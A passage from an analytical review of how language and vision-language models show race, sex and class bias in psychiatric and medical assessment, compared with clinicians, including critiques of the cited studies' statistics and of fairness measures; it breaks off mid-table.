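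Newer models have not reliably improved. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, repeated the test with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models from early 2025 that work through a problem in writing before they answer. For the median disease, o3-mini overrepresented Black patients by 44 percentage points and DeepSeek-R1 by 31, compared with 15 for GPT-4. In a sample of 20 cases, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning described the disease as "more prevalent in" some group but cited no figures. Docking and colleagues suggest that reasoning may strengthen stereotypes by bringing them up explicitly. That is plausible, but they took the GPT-4 figures from the earlier paper and did not test the same model with reasoning switched off.

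A newer model did somewhat better on heart disease. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* reports that GPT-4 overrepresented men among the patients it invented for 14 of 15 conditions, by an average of 30 percentage points. GPT-4o overrepresented men for 11 of the 15, by an average of 19 points, and women for the other four.

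Results from models trained largely on Chinese text show how much the direction of the difference from population rates can vary. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan to invent patients with hypertension, diabetes or hepatitis B, and compared the 8,289 usable cases with Chinese national surveys. The table shows the results for diabetes.

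| Share of patients with diabetes | National survey | Qwen | Ernie | Baichuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an ethnic minority | 7.5% | 20.2% | 2.1% | 0% |
| With a low income | 43.2% | 13.2% | 61.1% | 23.1% |
| With little education | 45.5% | 14.9% | 84.1% | 27.0% |

Ernie overrepresented poorer and less educated patients, while Qwen and Baichuan underrepresented them. Qwen also generated too many patients from ethnic minorities, and Baichuan generated none. Averaging the three models' results would make the errors look smaller than they are in any one model.

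The same study also tested diagnosis, including one psychiatric case in which the correct diagnosis was anxiety or a panic attack. The researchers varied the patient's education and other characteristics. Qwen listed the correct diagnosis among its top three in 98.3% of answers for patients with little education and 30.8% for patients with a university education. For all three models together, the figures were 53.3% and 31.8%. Almost all of this gap came from Qwen, since the figures imply that the other two models averaged about 31% for the less educated patients and 32% for the graduates.

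In this case, Qwen was more often right about the less educated patients. But that may be because it attributes less educated people's symptoms to anxiety more readily, which would be dangerous if the cause were a heart attack. Zack and colleagues found a similar difference by sex when they gave GPT-4 a case of breathlessness caused by a blood clot in the lung. GPT-4 correctly ranked the clot first for everybody, but ranked panic and anxiety about one place higher for women than for men. Neither result shows whether doctors' diagnoses would have differed more or less between these groups.

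### Models and professionals on the same cases

Most experiments with psychiatric vignettes also lack a human comparison. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West* cites a test by Chansiri and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed gender bias, particularly against women, when diagnosing borderline and narcissistic personality disorders.

*Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making* compares models with clinicians, but the bias it studies concerns a patient's history of trauma, not race, sex or class. In this bias, called trauma-related diagnostic overshadowing, a clinician who learns of a past trauma gives it too much weight, for example by diagnosing post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in someone whose symptoms point to another condition.

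In the original experiment, 232 mental-health professionals, mostly psychologists and social workers, each read two short cases, one describing obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and the other a substance use disorder. One of the cases also mentioned a serious car accident or a sexual assault. The trauma came after the symptoms had begun, and neither case justified a PTSD diagnosis. In January 2025, the researchers gave the same cases and questions to ChatGPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3, running each of the eight versions of the experiment 20 times per model.

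When they had to choose one diagnosis, the models did much better than the professionals.

| Correct diagnosis chosen | Professionals | Models |
|---|---|---|
| OCD, with a car accident | 64% | 100% |
| OCD, with a sexual assault | 46% | 91% |
| Substance use, with a car accident | 93% | 100% |
| Substance use, with a sexual assault | 84% | 99% |

In the OCD case with a sexual assault, 42% of the professionals chose PTSD, while the models chose it in 9% of their answers. The models were also better at choosing a treatment. For substance use with a sexual assault, 38% of the professionals chose the treatment that the researchers considered correct, while the models chose it in 99% of their answers.

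The advantage mostly disappeared when professionals and models rated how likely PTSD was on a scale from 1 to 7. For OCD with a sexual assault, professionals averaged 5.78 and models 5.65. For substance use with a sexual assault, professionals averaged 5.56 and models 6.03.

The comparison between models and professionals also covers only the cases that mention trauma. Overshadowing is the change that trauma causes, so measuring it requires the cases without trauma as well. The models' average PTSD rating for substance use without trauma was about 1.15, so a sexual assault raised it by 4.88 points. The professionals' rating cannot have started below 1, the bottom of the scale, so it rose by 4.56 points at most. The difference is small enough to be chance, but on this measure there is no sign that the models were less biased. (Some rise is reasonable, since sexual assault is especially likely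 to cause PTSD.)

The same gap affects the choice of diagnosis, because some professionals may have missed OCD even without any mention of trauma. Part of their lower score would then reflect lower general accuracy rather than overshadowing. The study supports the claim that these models were more accurate than professionals on two short written cases with misleading information. It gives weaker support to the claim that the models were less biased, and none to a claim about race or class.

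Levkovich and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 cases of depression and compared their treatment recommendations with earlier findings about French physicians. According to *Leveraging chatbots for enhanced decision-making*, the physicians tended to offer upper-class workers psychotherapy together with medication, and lower-class workers medication alone. Neither model's recommendations differed significantly between blue-collar and white-collar workers. Taken at face value, these results show less class bias in the models than in the physicians.

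However, the models had little room to differ on many of these cases. For mild depression, they recommended psychotherapy in 95% and 97.5% of cases, and for severe depression GPT-4 recommended psychotherapy with medication every time. A model that gives nearly everyone the same answer will look fair, which may be good enough when the answer follows treatment guidelines, as it did here. But the result does not show what the models would do when the guidelines leave more choice.

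Other comparisons with professionals mostly measure accuracy. *Applications of large language models in psychiatry* describes tests in which GPT-3.5 often rated suicide risk lower than professionals did, while GPT-4's ratings were similar to theirs. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health* cites tests in which models matched or beat professionals at recognising OCD and assessing suicide risk. These results don't rule out prejudice, because a model can be more accurate than clinicians on average and still make most of its mistakes about one group.

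*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed of these comparisons, tested ten newer models against 108 mostly early-career clinicians at three German hospitals. Each clinician watched one or more films of a trained performer playing patients with depression, mania and schizophrenia, while the models read transcripts. Both groups judged whether each of 100 symptoms was present, absent or impossible to assess, and three experts set the correct answers.

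GPT-5.1 assessed 72% of the symptoms correctly, and the average clinician 68%. Both did worst on schizophrenia (60% and 58%), the diagnosis with the best-documented racial disparity. Clinicians tended to give definite answers about symptoms that the interview did not allow them to judge, whereas GPT-5.1 tended to rate absent symptoms as impossible to assess. A clinician's expectations about a group can affect an assessment when the clinician fills in missing information, so the model's tendency to withhold judgment might reduce that risk. Lenz and colleagues could not test this because they did not vary the patient's identity. Psychiatry still lacks such a comparison, which repeating the experiment with the same script and patients of different races would provide.

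### Why less biased does not mean unbiased

A gap can harm patients even when it is smaller than the gap among clinicians. In the overshadowing study, Llama made all of the four models' wrong choices. For the OCD case that included a sexual assault, it diagnosed PTSD in 15 of its 40 answers (37.5%), which is not much better than the professionals' 42%. An average over the four models could badly mislead a clinic that uses only one of them.

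A model can also show less bias than clinicians on one decision and more on another. Zack and colleagues gave GPT-4 a case from an earlier study of cardiologists. The cardiologists had been more likely to rate angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, as highly valuable for men than for women, but their ratings of exercise stress tests did not differ significantly by the patient's sex. GPT-4 gave angiography a middling rating for all patients, with only a slightly higher average for men, but it rated the stress test as highly important for 71% of men and 58% of women.

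*Assessing Biases in Medical Decisions via Clinician and AI Chatbot Responses* found similar mismatches in May 2023, when it compared GPT-4 and Google's Bard with clinicians on 19 cases, none of them psychiatric. In one case, clinicians suggested coronary artery disease for both Black and White men. GPT-4 suggested it for those men and for White women, but not for Hispanic men, Hispanic women or Black women. The researchers kept only the first answer to each version of a case, so some of these differences may be random. They still illustrate that a model's bias can differ from clinicians' bias in kind as well as in strength.

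How bias varies among clinicians matters as well as its average size. Suppose that five of ten clinicians diagnose a disorder 20 percentage points more often in one group than in another with the same symptoms, and the other five show no gap, so the average gap is 10 points. If all ten adopted the answers of a model with a 6-point gap, the average would fall, but patients of the five unbiased clinicians would now face a 6-point gap. A second opinion would also help less, because the next clinic might use the same model. Clinicians can overrule a model, so the outcome would depend on how its advice changed their decisions.

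## Tests on recorded interviews, faces and voices

In Lenz and colleagues' experiment, clinicians watched films of patients while the models read only transcripts. Other researchers also give models information from the face and voice. A recording can show that someone speaks slowly or rarely smiles, which a transcript leaves out. It also reveals the person's sex and rough age, and often suggests their race, so a model can treat patients differently based on these traits even when nobody states them.

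### How a model detects depression in a recording

Many of these studies use DAIC-WOZ, a collection of interviews in which people talk to Ellie, a computer-generated interviewer, or E-DAIC, a larger version with 275 interviews averaging 16 minutes. Five of the ten studies in a table in *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* used one or both. Participants' PHQ-8 scores serve as the correct answers. The data include participants' sex but not their race, so researchers cannot use them to look for racial gaps.

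A typical system first turns the recording into numbers. One program measures facial muscle movements, gaze direction and head position in every frame. Another measures the pitch, loudness and steadiness of the voice, and a third produces a transcript. A classifier then learns which combinations go with a high PHQ-8 score. Some newer systems add an LLM. *Dynamic Summary Generation for Interpretable Multimodal Depression Detection* (Teng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which the LLM writes clinical summaries, which guide a network that combines text, sound and video.

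People with depression tend to speak more quietly and slowly, at a lower pitch and with longer pauses, according to *A gender-emotion interaction multi-task network for depression recognition via transformer-based multimodal fusion*. The meta-analysis *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* found that machine learning detected depression from language alone with an average accuracy of 80%. Accuracy was 84% for structured clinical interviews and 70% for free conversation between patients and therapists, perhaps because structured interviews include direct questions about mood.

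### What faces and voices give away

Several signs of depression overlap with ordinary differences between people. Low pitch is a sign of depression, for example, but men also have lower voices than women. Ageing changes the nerves and muscles involved in speech, and *Speech analysis for detecting depression in older adults* notes that these changes can resemble depression. The signs may also differ between groups. *Speech analysis and speech emotion recognition in mental disease* describes a study of 61 older Koreans with depression in which the relevant vocal features differed between men and women.

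Part of a model's apparent skill may therefore come from recognising what kind of person is speaking. *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression* reports on a speech model with an AUC of 0.93 at a single site but 0.63 when tested across sites. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random person with depression above a random person without it, so guessing scores 0.5. After the researchers removed the part of the signal that age and education could explain, the AUC fell to 0.59. The test group had only 39 people, so this last drop could be due to chance.

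VLMs can also recognise race from a face, although they make systematic errors. In *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026), two models labelled between 73% and 84% of Southeast Asian faces as East Asian. The review *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* reports that some networks can identify a patient's self-reported race from medical images in which no human expert can. Deleting the word "Black" from a patient's file may therefore still leave a model with information about race.

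Models may also misread emotion in some groups. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) cites a 2018 test of two commercial programs on photographs of professional basketball players. Both programs rated Black players' expressions as more negative than White players', and one rated Black players as angrier even when they smiled as much as White players.

Those programs are much older than today's VLMs, and the newer studies are not direct replacements. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) covers GPT-5 but swaps the gender in written captions, so it tests how models read text. *ERM-MinMaxGAP* (2026) tests LLMs that take speech as input and finds that combining several kinds of input often makes emotion recognition more accurate but does not reliably shrink the gap between men and women.

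### Sex gaps in speech-based detection

*Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that speech models learn to treat a female voice as evidence of depression. In the DAIC-WOZ interviews used for training, 24 of 63 women (38%) and 19 of 79 men (24%) had depression. In the test interviews, the rates were almost equal, at 7 of 24 women (29%) and 7 of 23 men (30%).

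This arrangement is useful for studying amplification because a model that flags more women than men in the test interviews has carried over a training gap that does not exist among the people tested. A difference of about 14 percentage points would reproduce the training gap, and only a larger one would amplify it. The test groups are so small, though, that a single answer changes a group's rate by 4 points. To correct the bias, Hu and colleagues train a second model on gender alone and subtract its influence from the prediction. They report that this reduced the bias and improved detection.

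Other gaps between the sexes reflect the test set more than the model. In *Domain Adversarial Training for Mitigating Gender Bias in Speech-based Mental Health Detection*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested three speech models on ten-second pieces of the E-DAIC interviews. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct. One model's F1 score for detecting depression was 62 out of 100 in women and 22 in men, which looks like a serious failure to recognise depressed men.

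However, 74% of the women's test pieces came from depressed speakers, compared with 19% of the men's, and F1 rises with the share of true cases. Tossing a coin for each piece would give an F1 of about 60 for women and 27 for men, so the model's gap is close to what guessing would produce.

Kim and colleagues then trained the models to hide the speaker's gender, and report that the average F1 rose by up to 13.29 points. The model with that gain has an overall F1 of 58 for detecting depression, but only 49 for women and 34 for men. An overall F1 must lie between the two groups' scores, so these figures cannot all describe the same predictions.

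Results were also better for women than for men in most of the tests in *Diagnosis of depression based on facial multimodal data*. The paper suggests that unbalanced data may be the cause. Results were more even in *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, a larger study of real care. Its model, which combined voice and words, had an AUC between 0.79 and 0.85 in all major subgroups and PHQ-8 levels, although it underestimated the most severe depression.

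### Two small vision-language models

*FAIR_XAI*, by Chiang and colleagues, tests Qwen2-VL (2 billion parameters) and Phi-3.5-Vision (4.2 billion) on depression itself. Both VLMs date from 2024 and are far smaller than the leading models of December 2026.

One dataset contained 56 test interviews from E-DAIC, 17 of them with people who had depression according to the PHQ-8. The other came from a laboratory where 11 people met a wellbeing coach weekly, for a total of 44 sessions. Chiang and colleagues removed sessions with missing values, which left 41. The laboratory data have no depression score, so their "depressed" label comes from a questionnaire about positive and negative feelings.

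Chiang and colleagues gave both models facial and vocal measurements as numbers in a text prompt, without any images or sound, along with the person's gender and, for the laboratory sessions, race. They did this to separate errors of reasoning from errors of perception, so the results cannot show whether a VLM would misread a Black patient's face. If the measuring software made more errors on some faces than on others, the models' input would also contain those errors.

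The model was given an ordinary prompt, then a fairness prompt with instructions to reason step by step, rely only on the clinical measurements, ignore gender and race, apply the same standard to everyone and correct any demographic assumption it noticed. The fairness prompt still stated the person's gender. Deleting that line would have been a simpler precaution, although the pitch of the voice might still have revealed the person's gender.

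| Model and data | Called depressed, ordinary prompt | Called depressed, fairness prompt | True cases found, ordinary prompt | True cases found, fairness prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, interviews | 54 of 56 | 55 of 56 | 17 of 17 | 17 of 17 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision, interviews | 14 of 56 | 29 of 56 | 10 of 17 | 14 of 17 |
| Qwen2-VL, laboratory | 39 of 41 | 6 of 34 | 23 of 24 | 5 of 20 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision, laboratory | 30 of 41 | 28 of 41 | 18 of 24 | 16 of 24 |

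With the ordinary prompt, Qwen2-VL's equal-opportunity gap on the interviews was already zero, because the model called almost everyone depressed and so found every true case in both sexes. Chiang and colleagues nonetheless report that the fairness prompt "achieved perfect equal opportunity", with a severe loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell only from 33.9% to 32.1%, a difference of one person. Calling nobody depressed would have been right 69.6% of the time.

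**The sex gap in the interviews.** Phi-3.5-Vision was more discriminating. Chiang and colleagues do not publish its answers by sex, but the counts below reproduce all six gender measures they report for it. Kim and colleagues' breakdown of the E-DAIC test set indicates that women are the smaller group.

| Phi-3.5-Vision, interviews | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed according to the PHQ-8 | 8 of 13 (62%) | 9 of 43 (21%) |
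| Called depressed, ordinary prompt | 6 of 13 (46%) | 8 of 43 (19%) |
| Called depressed, fairness prompt | 9 of 13 (69%) | 20 of 43 (47%) |
| True cases found, ordinary prompt | 5 of 8 | 5 of 9 |
| True cases found, fairness prompt | 7 of 8 | 7 of 9 |

The gap between women and men was 41 percentage points on the questionnaire and 28 in the model's answers, so the model narrowed it. The disparate impact ratio was 0.40, far below the usual warning level of 0.8, but a model that matched the questionnaire perfectly would have scored even lower, at 0.34. The fairness prompt raised the ratio to 0.67, mainly because false alarms among men rose from 3 to 13. The equal-opportunity gap was 0.07 before the prompt and 0.10 after, and in both cases detecting one person more or fewer would have reversed its direction.

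Only the laboratory data include race. The published rates are consistent with 29 sessions with White participants and 12 with participants of other races. At four sessions per person, those 12 would come from about three people.

The questionnaire labelled 62% of White participants' sessions and 50% of non-White participants' sessions as depressed. With the ordinary prompt, Phi-3.5-Vision reversed this gap, giving that label to 69% and 83%. The fairness prompt changed the figures to 69% and 67% and reduced the equal-opportunity gap from 0.33 to zero, but only because the model missed more cases among non-White participants. It found four of their six depressed sessions instead of all six, and still found 12 of 18 among White participants. Chiang and colleagues also warn that the model's answers became worse than chance with the fairness prompt.

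Chiang and colleagues base their claim that the prompt amplified racial bias on Qwen2-VL, whose equal-opportunity gap rose from 0.06 to 0.47. The second figure covers only 34 of the 41 sessions, and they do not explain why the other seven are missing. In those 34, the model detected 2 of 15 depressed sessions among White participants and 3 of 5 among the others. Chiang and colleagues suggest that making a model explain itself may lead it to rely more on biased associations. Five detected cases are too few to support that, and the more obvious change is that the model went from flagging nearly everyone to flagging hardly anyone.

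**Combining words, voice and face.** In a second approach, Chiang and colleagues used each VLM only to convert the interview transcripts into numbers. They then trained a small classifier on these numbers together with voice and face measurements. The table shows the classifier's accuracy and its equal-opportunity gap between the sexes.

| Input | Qwen2-VL accuracy | Gap | Phi-3.5-Vision accuracy | Gap |
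|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 67.9% | 0.153 | 71.4% | 0.250 |
| Voice | 37.5% | 0.165 | 69.6% | 0 |
| Face | 30.4% | 0 | 35.7% | 0.206 |
| Words and voice | 30.4% | 0.059 | 57.1% | 0.388 |
| Words and face | 57.1% | 0.418 | 66.1% | 0.224 |
| Voice and face | 33.9% | 0.222 | 37.5% | 0.306 |
| All three | 60.7% | 0.306 | 62.5% | 0.106 |

Both zeros come from classifiers that gave everyone the same answer. Only one combination, Phi-3.5-Vision with text alone, was more accurate than calling nobody depressed. Chiang and colleagues conclude that adding voice and face reduces the bias in text, but for Qwen2-VL the gap doubled when they added both. Some of the gaps, such as 0.106, are also impossible if the test set had 8 depressed women and 9 depressed men, since the closest possible values are 0.097 and 0.111. It is safest to conclude that the table shows no reliable effect of any kind of input.

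Another method added a penalty during training to discourage the classifier from relying on any measurement that was both important to its prediction and strongly correlated with gender. At both penalty strengths tested, the classifier labelled nobody as depressed, which closed the gap between the sexes but made the tool useless.

**The quality of explanations.** Chiang and colleagues also compared the models' explanations across groups, using a measure called ΔREF:

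ΔREF = |P(good explanation | minority group) − P(good explanation | majority group)|

An explanation counts as good if it rests on valid measurements from the prompt, and as poor if it cites made-up evidence, relies on the person's identity or contradicts the data. If 80% of explanations were good for one group and 60% for the other, ΔREF would be 0.2.

For Qwen2-VL in the laboratory, the reported ΔREF for gender is 0.997 with the ordinary prompt and 0.985 with the fairness prompt. These values would mean that nearly every explanation was good for one gender and nearly none for the other. Neither value is possible with so few sessions. With 41 sessions, the largest difference below 1 is 39/40, or 0.975, and with 34 it is lower. Chiang and colleagues do not state who or what judged the explanations, so the source of the problem is unclear. They treat the small fall in ΔREF as a sign of fairer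 reasoning, but these numbers cannot support that conclusion.

### Facial movements in two settings

In *Context Matters*, Bilalpur, Hinduja and colleagues (2026) compared two methods of analysing video, neither of which uses a language model. The classical method measures facial muscle and head movements and feeds the measurements to a simple classifier. The deep-learning method uses features that a network learned from nine million face images. The researchers tested both on videos of 148 mothers with low incomes discussing a family problem with their child, and on videos of 135 sessions in which clinicians interviewed 50 patients during treatment for depression.

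The fairness score compares two groups' detection rates and false-alarm rates. Each comparison divides the lower rate by the higher one, and the score is the smaller of the two results, so 1 means no difference between the groups. The accuracy figures average the results for depressed and non-depressed people, so guessing would score 50%.

| | Classical | Deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| Mothers, accuracy | 62.3% | 59.7% |
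| Mothers, fairness by race | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Patients, accuracy | 63.4% | 58.3% |
| Patients, fairness by race | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Patients, fairness by sex | 0.80 | 0.74 |

The two methods were about equally fair among the mothers, and the classical one was fairer among the patients. The paper's conclusion mistakenly swaps the two settings. Using facial muscle movements alone was fairer still among the patients, scoring 0.87 for race and 0.98 for sex. The patients' race scores depend on 16 sessions with seven non-White people. If about 40% of those sessions were free of depression, as in the whole sample, one extra false alarm would change the group's false-alarm rate by around 16 percentage points. The score also doesn't indicate which group fared worse, so it cannot show whether the models followed an existing prejudice.

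Models trained in one setting and tested in the other were right 45% to 54% of the time, about as often as guessing. A clinic should not assume that a tool's accuracy or fairness in one kind of conversation will carry over to another.

### Judging illness from a photograph

Chiang and colleagues' prompts required an answer of "Depressed" or "Not Depressed", even if the evidence was too weak for either. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested whether VLMs decline to answer when they should. It showed eight models 1,505 photographs of faces and asked 69 questions about each, on hiring, law and healthcare. Eight of the healthcare questions were multiple choice, such as whether the person looked sick, was in pain or needed urgent attention. For seven of the eight, the correct answer was "Cannot tell", because a face alone doesn't provide enough information.

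On average, the eight models answered 56.5% of these healthcare questions correctly. Scores ranged from 4.4% for Llama 3.2 Vision to 98.5% for Ovis2.5, a model of similar size. GPT-5.2, the only commercial model, scored 77.7%. Unsupported guessing was thus the main failure of the weaker models, but four of the eight were right more than three-quarters of the time.

Differences between groups were small by comparison. The average healthcare gap in unfavourable answers, such as "sick" or "urgent", was 2.1 percentage points by sex and 3.4 by race. However, a model can treat groups equally and still judge very poorly. Across all three subjects, Llama 3.2 Vision assigned a role or condition in 99% of the cases where it should have declined, and that rate varied by only 0.7 points between groups. Its healthcare answers were less even, with 58% unfavourable for men and 46% for women.

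Khazaie and colleagues also report ratios, some of which look much larger. InternVL3 gave unfavourable healthcare answers for 0.9% of Black people and 0.1% of Asian people, a ninefold difference. But given the number of photographs and questions, 0.1% is about one answer. One or two more unfavourable answers for Asian people would have cut the ratio to about a half or a third of its size.

*FairLens* did not test whether models judged anyone to look depressed, anxious or psychotic. Its prompts also described the person as being in a healthcare-related setting, which may have led some models to identify the person as a patient.

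### Chest X-rays as the nearest comparison

There is very little published evidence on VLMs in psychiatry. Chiang and colleagues tested two small models on recordings of 67 people but gave the models no images. They cite one other project, in which a robot used a small VLM to assess children's wellbeing. Many other audits of VLMs in healthcare are about different questions. For example, *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (Siddiqui, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) examines which faces models associate with jobs such as nurse or psychiatrist, so its results concern staff, not patients. None of these studies compares a VLM with clinicians assessing the same psychiatric patients.

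The nearest comparison of that kind comes from radiology. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used 666 images to compare three radiologists with CheXzero, a VLM trained on chest X-rays and their radiology reports. For each condition, they calculated the share of affected patients whom the model or the radiologists missed, and how much that share differed between demographic groups.

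The model was about as accurate as the radiologists, or better, on the three conditions the paper presents in most detail. But its gaps between groups were larger on all three, whether the comparison was by sex, age or race, or between Black women and White men. This is amplification relative to clinicians, and the test is more direct than most in psychiatry because the model and the radiologists read the same images. In a separate test on a much larger collection, the model wrongly classified women, Black patients and young adults as healthy more often than others.

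The size of the racial gap is less certain than the paper suggests. Black patients account for about 5% of the full collection that supplied the 666 images. If the test set has the same mix, it contains around 36 images of Black patients, and only some of them show any given condition. Yang and colleagues report extremely small p-values, one of them below 10⁻²⁰⁰, but these probably come from comparing 1,000 resampled versions of the same data, which can make even an unreliable difference look certain. The study also used only three radiologists, which is a small sample of human judgement.

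The model could identify characteristics that the radiologists could not. On 480 X-rays, a simple classifier reading the model's internal numbers recognised Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, while the radiologists identified race little better than chance. Yang and colleagues think this information might cause the missed diagnoses, but the two findings do not prove it. When they added the patient's identity to the prompt, the gaps shrank for some conditions but not for pneumonia.

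This result does not apply directly to psychiatry, for two reasons. Radiologists can barely tell a patient's race from an X-ray, so racial prejudice has little chance to affect their readings, whereas a psychiatrist sees and hears the patient. A model with the same gap as CheXzero could therefore be more biased than radiologists but less biased than psychiatrists. X-ray findings are also easier to verify than a psychiatric diagnosis, so it is easier to tell whether the model or the radiologist was wrong.

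Newer general-purpose models show smaller and less consistent differences in radiology. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 published cases, each with eight combinations of race and sex, and collected 123,552 answers. With a basic prompt, ten differences in accuracy between groups were statistically significant. In four of the ten, the models were less accurate for Black patients. The study describes this as disproportionate, but with four racial groups, chance alone would produce two or three.

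When the researchers asked the models to reason step by step, no significant differences remained. Chiang and colleagues also asked for step-by-step reasoning in their fairness prompt, but their results were much less consistent. However, their models were far smaller, and they had a few dozen sessions instead of thousands of answers.

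## What an audit of outcomes alone cannot show

Most of the tests described so far are outcome audits, which compare a model's final answers or error rates across groups. A process audit compares how the model reaches its answers, using its explanations or internal states as evidence. A prejudiced model can pass an outcome audit, and a fair one can fail it. The simplest reason is that the answers used as the standard may be biased.

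### When the correct answers are biased

The best-known example comes from general medicine. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program predicted each patient's future costs, assuming that sicker patients cost more. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But Black patients cost less than equally ill White patients because they received less treatment. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, Black patients with scores at the 97th percentile, the cut-off for automatic selection, had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. Of the patients selected automatically, 17.7% were Black, and the researchers calculated that the figure would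 have been 46.5% without the bias.

This program would have passed an audit that compared its scores with actual costs. The researchers found the problem because they also had data on illness. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of cost and chronic illness, which reduced one measure of the bias by 86%.

Recorded diagnoses can mislead an audit in the same way. *Racial differences in diagnosis of perinatal mood and anxiety disorders* (Hall, Montoya and colleagues, 2026) linked a survey of new mothers on Medicaid in Michigan to their insurance claims. All 1,216 respondents in the analysis had reported symptoms of depression during pregnancy or after the birth. The claims contained a diagnosis of a mood or anxiety disorder for 44.5% of the White women and 27.2% of the Black women. The study cannot separate the possible causes, which include clinicians'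 bias, less screening and patients' reluctance to disclose symptoms.

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 White and 1,000 Black patients. In each group, 200 patients have depression, and doctors record it at the Michigan rates. Model A reproduces the records exactly. Model B finds 150 of the 200 cases in each group, including all the recorded ones, and never flags a patient who doesn't have depression.

| | White patients | Black patients |
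|---|---|---|
| Have depression | 200 | 200 |
| Have depression according to the records | 89 | 54 |
| Model A, recorded cases found | 89 of 89 | 54 of 54 |
| Model A, true cases found | 89 of 200 (44.5%) | 54 of 200 (27%) |
| Model B, true cases found | 150 of 200 (75%) | 150 of 200 (75%) |
| Model B, false alarms according to the records | 61 of 911 (6.7%) | 96 of 946 (10.1%) |

Model B treats the two groups equally, and Model A misses almost three-quarters of the depressed Black patients. But when both are scored against the records, Model A is perfect, with no equal-opportunity gap and no amplification, and Model B seems to raise more false alarms about Black patients.

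More data would not solve this problem. In an experiment in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), relabelling some of a disadvantaged group's positive cases as negative before training harmed fairness considerably more than having few members of the group in the data. Biased labels can also exaggerate a gap. In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025), a study of medical images, a model's gap between age groups looked 40% larger when measured against biased labels than against more reliable ones.

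Changing the label a model is trained on can reverse the direction of its bias. Wong, Saini and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders*, trained conventional prediction models, not LLMs, on the records of 19,430 patients who had given birth at a Los Angeles hospital. They cite earlier models that used recorded diagnoses as the label and predicted more risk for White women than for Black women. Their own models used depression questionnaires instead, and missed a smaller share of cases among minority patients than among White patients, by 18 percentage points.

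However, the new models flagged minority patients 24 percentage points more often than White patients. Minority patients did screen positive more often on the PHQ-9, with an odds ratio of 1.47, but that corresponds to a difference of at most about 10 points. The models therefore seem to have amplified the gap in their PHQ-9 labels. This may be partly because the researchers balanced the training data between positive and negative cases, which makes a model flag more people in every group.

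### Do questionnaires work alike across groups?

Questionnaire scores are a better standard than diagnoses only if equally depressed people from different groups score alike. Researchers usually test this separately for each question, by checking whether people with the same overall level of depression answer it similarly whatever their group.

The results on race are mostly reassuring. *Assessing the differential item functioning of PHQ-9 items* (2023) sampled 14,000 American patients from seven racial and ethnic groups. Every question showed a statistically significant difference between groups, but all the differences were too small to matter clinically. *Measurement invariance testing of the PHQ-9 in a multi-ethnic population in Europe* found that the questions worked alike in six ethnic groups in the Netherlands.

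*Anxiety and depression screening across diverse populations* (2025), a study of 9,338 American students, found that the PHQ-9 worked similarly for Black and White students of the same sex, but that men often scored lower than women with the same underlying depression. The tests on recorded interviews used PHQ-8 scores as the correct answers, so they could not show whether a model missed the same depressed men as the questionnaire.

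Testing questions one by one also misses under-reporting when a group under-reports every symptom to a similar degree, because its members then look less depressed. Wong and colleagues cite studies in which low-income Black women reported milder symptoms than other women with equivalent diagnoses.

Depression may also take a form that the questions do not emphasise. Ronaldson, Ramasawmy and colleagues (2026), in *Ability to detect depression in ethnic minority groups*, looked for evidence of past depression in 502,140 British volunteers, using medical records, self-reports and a questionnaire other than the PHQ. After adjustment for age, sex, deprivation and physical illness, Black participants' odds of being identified as having had depression were 0.40 times those of White participants. Among those identified, Black participants were less likely than White participants to report prolonged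 sadness, and their odds of having a pattern of mainly physical symptoms were 1.70 times as high. A screening tool that focuses on sadness could miss such people. But the study cannot rule out that depression was less common among the Black volunteers, who may not be typical of Black people in Britain.

### Measures that cannot all be satisfied

Even with perfect records, an auditor has to choose a measure of fairness, and the measures can conflict. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) summarises a result from 2017 work by Kleinberg and colleagues and by Chouldechova. When groups differ in how often they are ill, a model cannot simultaneously flag them equally often, make errors at equal rates in each, and give equally reliable predictions for each.

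The conflict between the last two follows from a short formula. If *r* is the share of a group that is ill, *d* the share of ill people the model detects, and *f* the share of healthy people it wrongly flags, then

P(ill | flagged) = (d × r) / [d × r + f × (1 − r)]

If *d* and *f* are the same for two groups but *r* differs, a positive result must be more reliable in one group than in the other, unless the model detects no one or never raises a false alarm.

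A new model with equal error rates can illustrate this in the invented clinic from earlier, where 40 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men have depression.

| | Women | Men |
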